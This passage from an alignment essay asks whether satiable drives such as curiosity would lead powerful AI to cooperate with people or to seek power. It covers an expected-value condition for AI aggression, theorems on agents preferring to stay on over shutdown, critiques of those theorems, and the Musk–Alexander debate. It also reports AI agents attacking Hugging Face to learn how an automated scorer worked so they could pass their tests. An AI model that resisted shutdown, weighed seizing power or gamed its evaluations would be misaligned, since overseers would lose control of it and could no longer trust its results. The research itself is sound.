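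In symbols, aggression pays if

p × S + (1 − p) × F > C

where p is the chance that aggression succeeds, S is the value of success, F is the value of failure and C is the value of cooperating. Suppose people offer an agent 1 unit of resources out of a possible 100, and failure would leave it with nothing. If the agent values every unit equally, aggression is worth trying whenever its chance of success exceeds 1%. If 1 unit satisfies the agent completely, S and C are equal and aggression never pays.

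This depends on the agent believing the offer. If it thinks people will keep their promise only half the time, C falls to 0.5, and even the easily satisfied agent will fight if its chance of success exceeds 50%. Shulman therefore recommends credible commitments alongside modest demands. In such an agreement, people's reputation for honesty may matter as much as the agent's design.

Satiable curiosity weakens the argument only if the agent's other wants are satiable too. Suppose curiosity can give the agent at most 1 point, which people are happy to supply, but the agent also values computing power at 0.01 points per unit without limit. Seizing 1,000 units would give it 10 points, so even a weak want can outweigh curiosity if it has no limit. Redwood Research's proposal to satisfy AI preferences that require few resources faces a similar limit if an AI system also has preferences that require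 many.

*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* considers whether people and powerful AI could trade peacefully. It compares this to mutualism in biology, where each group benefits from what the other provides. It contrasts mutualism with Bostrom's parable of sparrows who plan to bring an owl into their nest, and leaves open which outcome is more likely. A curious agent could be a natural trading partner, since people could give it new puzzles or access to a telescope in return for its answers. However, if it soon tired of every puzzle and needed ever larger telescopes, people would have to offer it more and more to keep the peace. Mutualism also often occurs between groups that don't threaten each other, which might not be true of people and powerful AI.

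These arguments about incentives show that satiation could make cooperation attractive in a much wider range of circumstances, but not that anyone knows how to train an agent to have only satiable wants. Pihlakas's agents failed to learn to eat the right amount, which is a reason to doubt that anyone does.

### Keeping options open

Omohundro and Bostrom argue informally, while *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Alexander Turner and colleagues, 2019) proves related results for agents in small mathematical worlds. The paper compares what an agent would do under many goals, each of which assigns a fixed reward to every state of the world.

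Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four states, and in 18 of them the highest reward is in one of the three states the agent can reach by staying on. If staying on led to 99 states, it would be best in 99% of cases. Staying on is usually best because it gives the agent more states to choose from, even though the agent places no value on survival itself.

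As *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains, Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They define it as

power = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of (best achievable value − reward in the present state)

The best achievable value is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get from now on. The formula subtracts the present reward because the agent gets it whatever it does next. The first factor keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If the rewards in the example are random numbers between 0 and 1, the agent's power is 0.50 after choosing to shut down and 0.75 after choosing to stay on.

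One of their results concerns irreversible actions, meaning those that permanently cut the agent off from its present state. If another action offers equivalents of all the same futures, that alternative will tend to leave the agent with at least as much power. This counts against self-destructive novelty, since destruction leaves an agent with almost no options. The same preference for options favours acquiring resources, which usually let an agent reach more states. It doesn't rule out every irreversible act, since in the earlier example of a one-way door, more new states lay behind the door than in front of it.

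Turner and colleagues' results do not apply directly to a curiosity drive, because the reward for novelty depends on what the agent has already seen. Researchers could include that history in the state, but if they then swapped the rewards among states, most of the resulting goals would be unrelated to novelty.

The results also count how many goals favour an option, but they don't measure how strongly. If satiation makes every reward in the example 1,000 times smaller, staying on is still best in 18 of 24 cases, but its average advantage falls from 0.25 to 0.00025. Satiation can therefore make power almost worthless to an agent that still prefers it, and a tiny penalty for staying on would change the agent's choice. If the drive is completely satisfied and all four rewards are zero, the agent has no reason to prefer either option.

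Satisficing weakens the argument less than it might seem. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extend the power-seeking results to agents that do not choose the best option. The main condition is that the agent is retargetable, which roughly means that changing its goal can redirect its choices. Examples include agents that take the best of a few randomly sampled plans, and one kind of satisficer.

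In the shutdown example, suppose the rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in a random order, and a satisficer chooses at random between the two states worth at least 3. Because the order is random, each state is equally likely to be chosen. So if staying on requires no sacrifice, the satisficer stays on 75% of the time, as often as a maximiser. It would give up less than a maximiser to stay on, because it treats rewards of 3 and 4 as equally good.

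The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test Bostrom's list of convergent goals. He concluded that if an agent's desires are random, we should not consider its choices more likely than not to promote its survival or its acquisition of resources. One objection is that his models leave out actions that put an agent in a better position to pursue its goals later, and this later advantage is the main reason to expect an agent to want resources. Designers also do not choose goals at random, so neither Gallow's calculations nor those based on counting goals give the odds for an actual AI system.

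Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* describes instrumental convergence as the idea that many agents will find power conducive to their goals and will therefore pursue it. Satiation weakens the step from finding power useful to pursuing it. Power might help an agent gain the last 0.001 points of its curiosity, but the agent need not pursue power if doing so would lose it more points than that.

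### Would an optimiser get bored?

In *In Praise of Boredom*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes the hope that any intelligent agent would eventually get bored with acquiring things. He agrees that any agent has to divide its effort between using the best method it knows and looking for a better one, but he thinks human boredom does more than manage this trade-off. In his view, evolution may have given people boredom to make them explore, but they now value a steady supply of novelty for its own sake.

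His example of an agent without this value is a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible. It would spend some resources looking for better ways to harvest stars and make paperclips. As these searches became less productive, it would spend less on them and repeat its best method indefinitely. It might harvest for a long time before making a single paperclip. An agent can therefore acquire resources without limit even if it never wants anything new.

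A reader of Yudkowsky's essay replied that even people don't typically get bored in the way he describes, and that many are happy to succeed in the same way year after year. Another objection is that an efficient searcher would avoid repeating itself while most possibilities remained unexplored. The paperclip machine stops exploring only because it runs out of better methods, but in a changing world something like boredom might last, as it did in the simulations by Agrawal and colleagues.

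These objections suggest that many agents would explore, sometimes for a long time. But they would explore to serve their other goals, and they would stop when the information was no longer worth the resources needed to get it. This kind of exploration does not make an agent tire of a method that works. If designers want an agent to become satiated, they will probably have to build that in.

Agents can also seek information as a means to another goal, so it is risky to infer curiosity or boredom from their behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conducted for the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined a July 2026 attack by AI agents on the company Hugging Face. They found that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how an automated scorer worked in order to pass their tests, rather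 than to relieve boredom.

### Would people stay interesting?

In 2023, Elon Musk argued while describing his plans for xAI that a "maximally curious" AI would want to keep humanity because a universe with people is more interesting than one without them, just as Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars. He preferred making an AI curious to programming morality into it, since someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

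Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that scientists are curious about fruit flies, and this usually ends badly for the flies. Part of his argument relies on local satiation. Even if an AI found human flourishing interesting, it would eventually know a great deal about it and want to learn something else. He notes that scientists have sometimes built colonies of contented rats, but went back to other experiments once they had seen what happened. He imagines the AI finally taking the Earth apart to build an enormous particle accelerator.

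Musk could answer that people keep producing new books, inventions and quarrels, so an AI could tire of each one and still value the people who produce them. But the AI might need fewer resources to scan people and run simulations of them, and Alexander doubts that it would care whether the simulated people were conscious. The AI might also make half of humanity suffer as a control group. Being interesting gives people some protection only while nothing else interests the AI more, and it doesn't protect them from experiments.

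Musk's plan still wouldn't work if the AI's curiosity were satiable, because the plan depends on the AI staying interested in people. If its curiosity as a whole were satisfied, the AI would have less reason to build the accelerator, but it would also have less reason to keep people around, and would need some other reason to treat them well.

Alexander also doubts that anyone could build the AI that Musk describes. Trainers can reward actions that look curious, such as exploring a jungle or sending probes to Neptune's moons, but several goals could produce those actions. The AI might, for example, want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. That goal would be fully satisfied once the AI had located every atom. Alexander points out that the AI could also satisfy it by destroying the solar system, since there would be no atoms left to locate.

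If Anyone Builds It's *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* makes a similar criticism after an incident with xAI's chatbot, Grok. Grok was instructed not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them well, and it called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. The incident provides little evidence about curiosity, but it illustrates how far a system's behaviour can depart from what its designers wanted.

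Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Its owner could tell it to be maximally curious and, if it began dissecting people, tell it to stop. An AI whose only goal was curiosity would have no reason to obey unless its curiosity was already satisfied.
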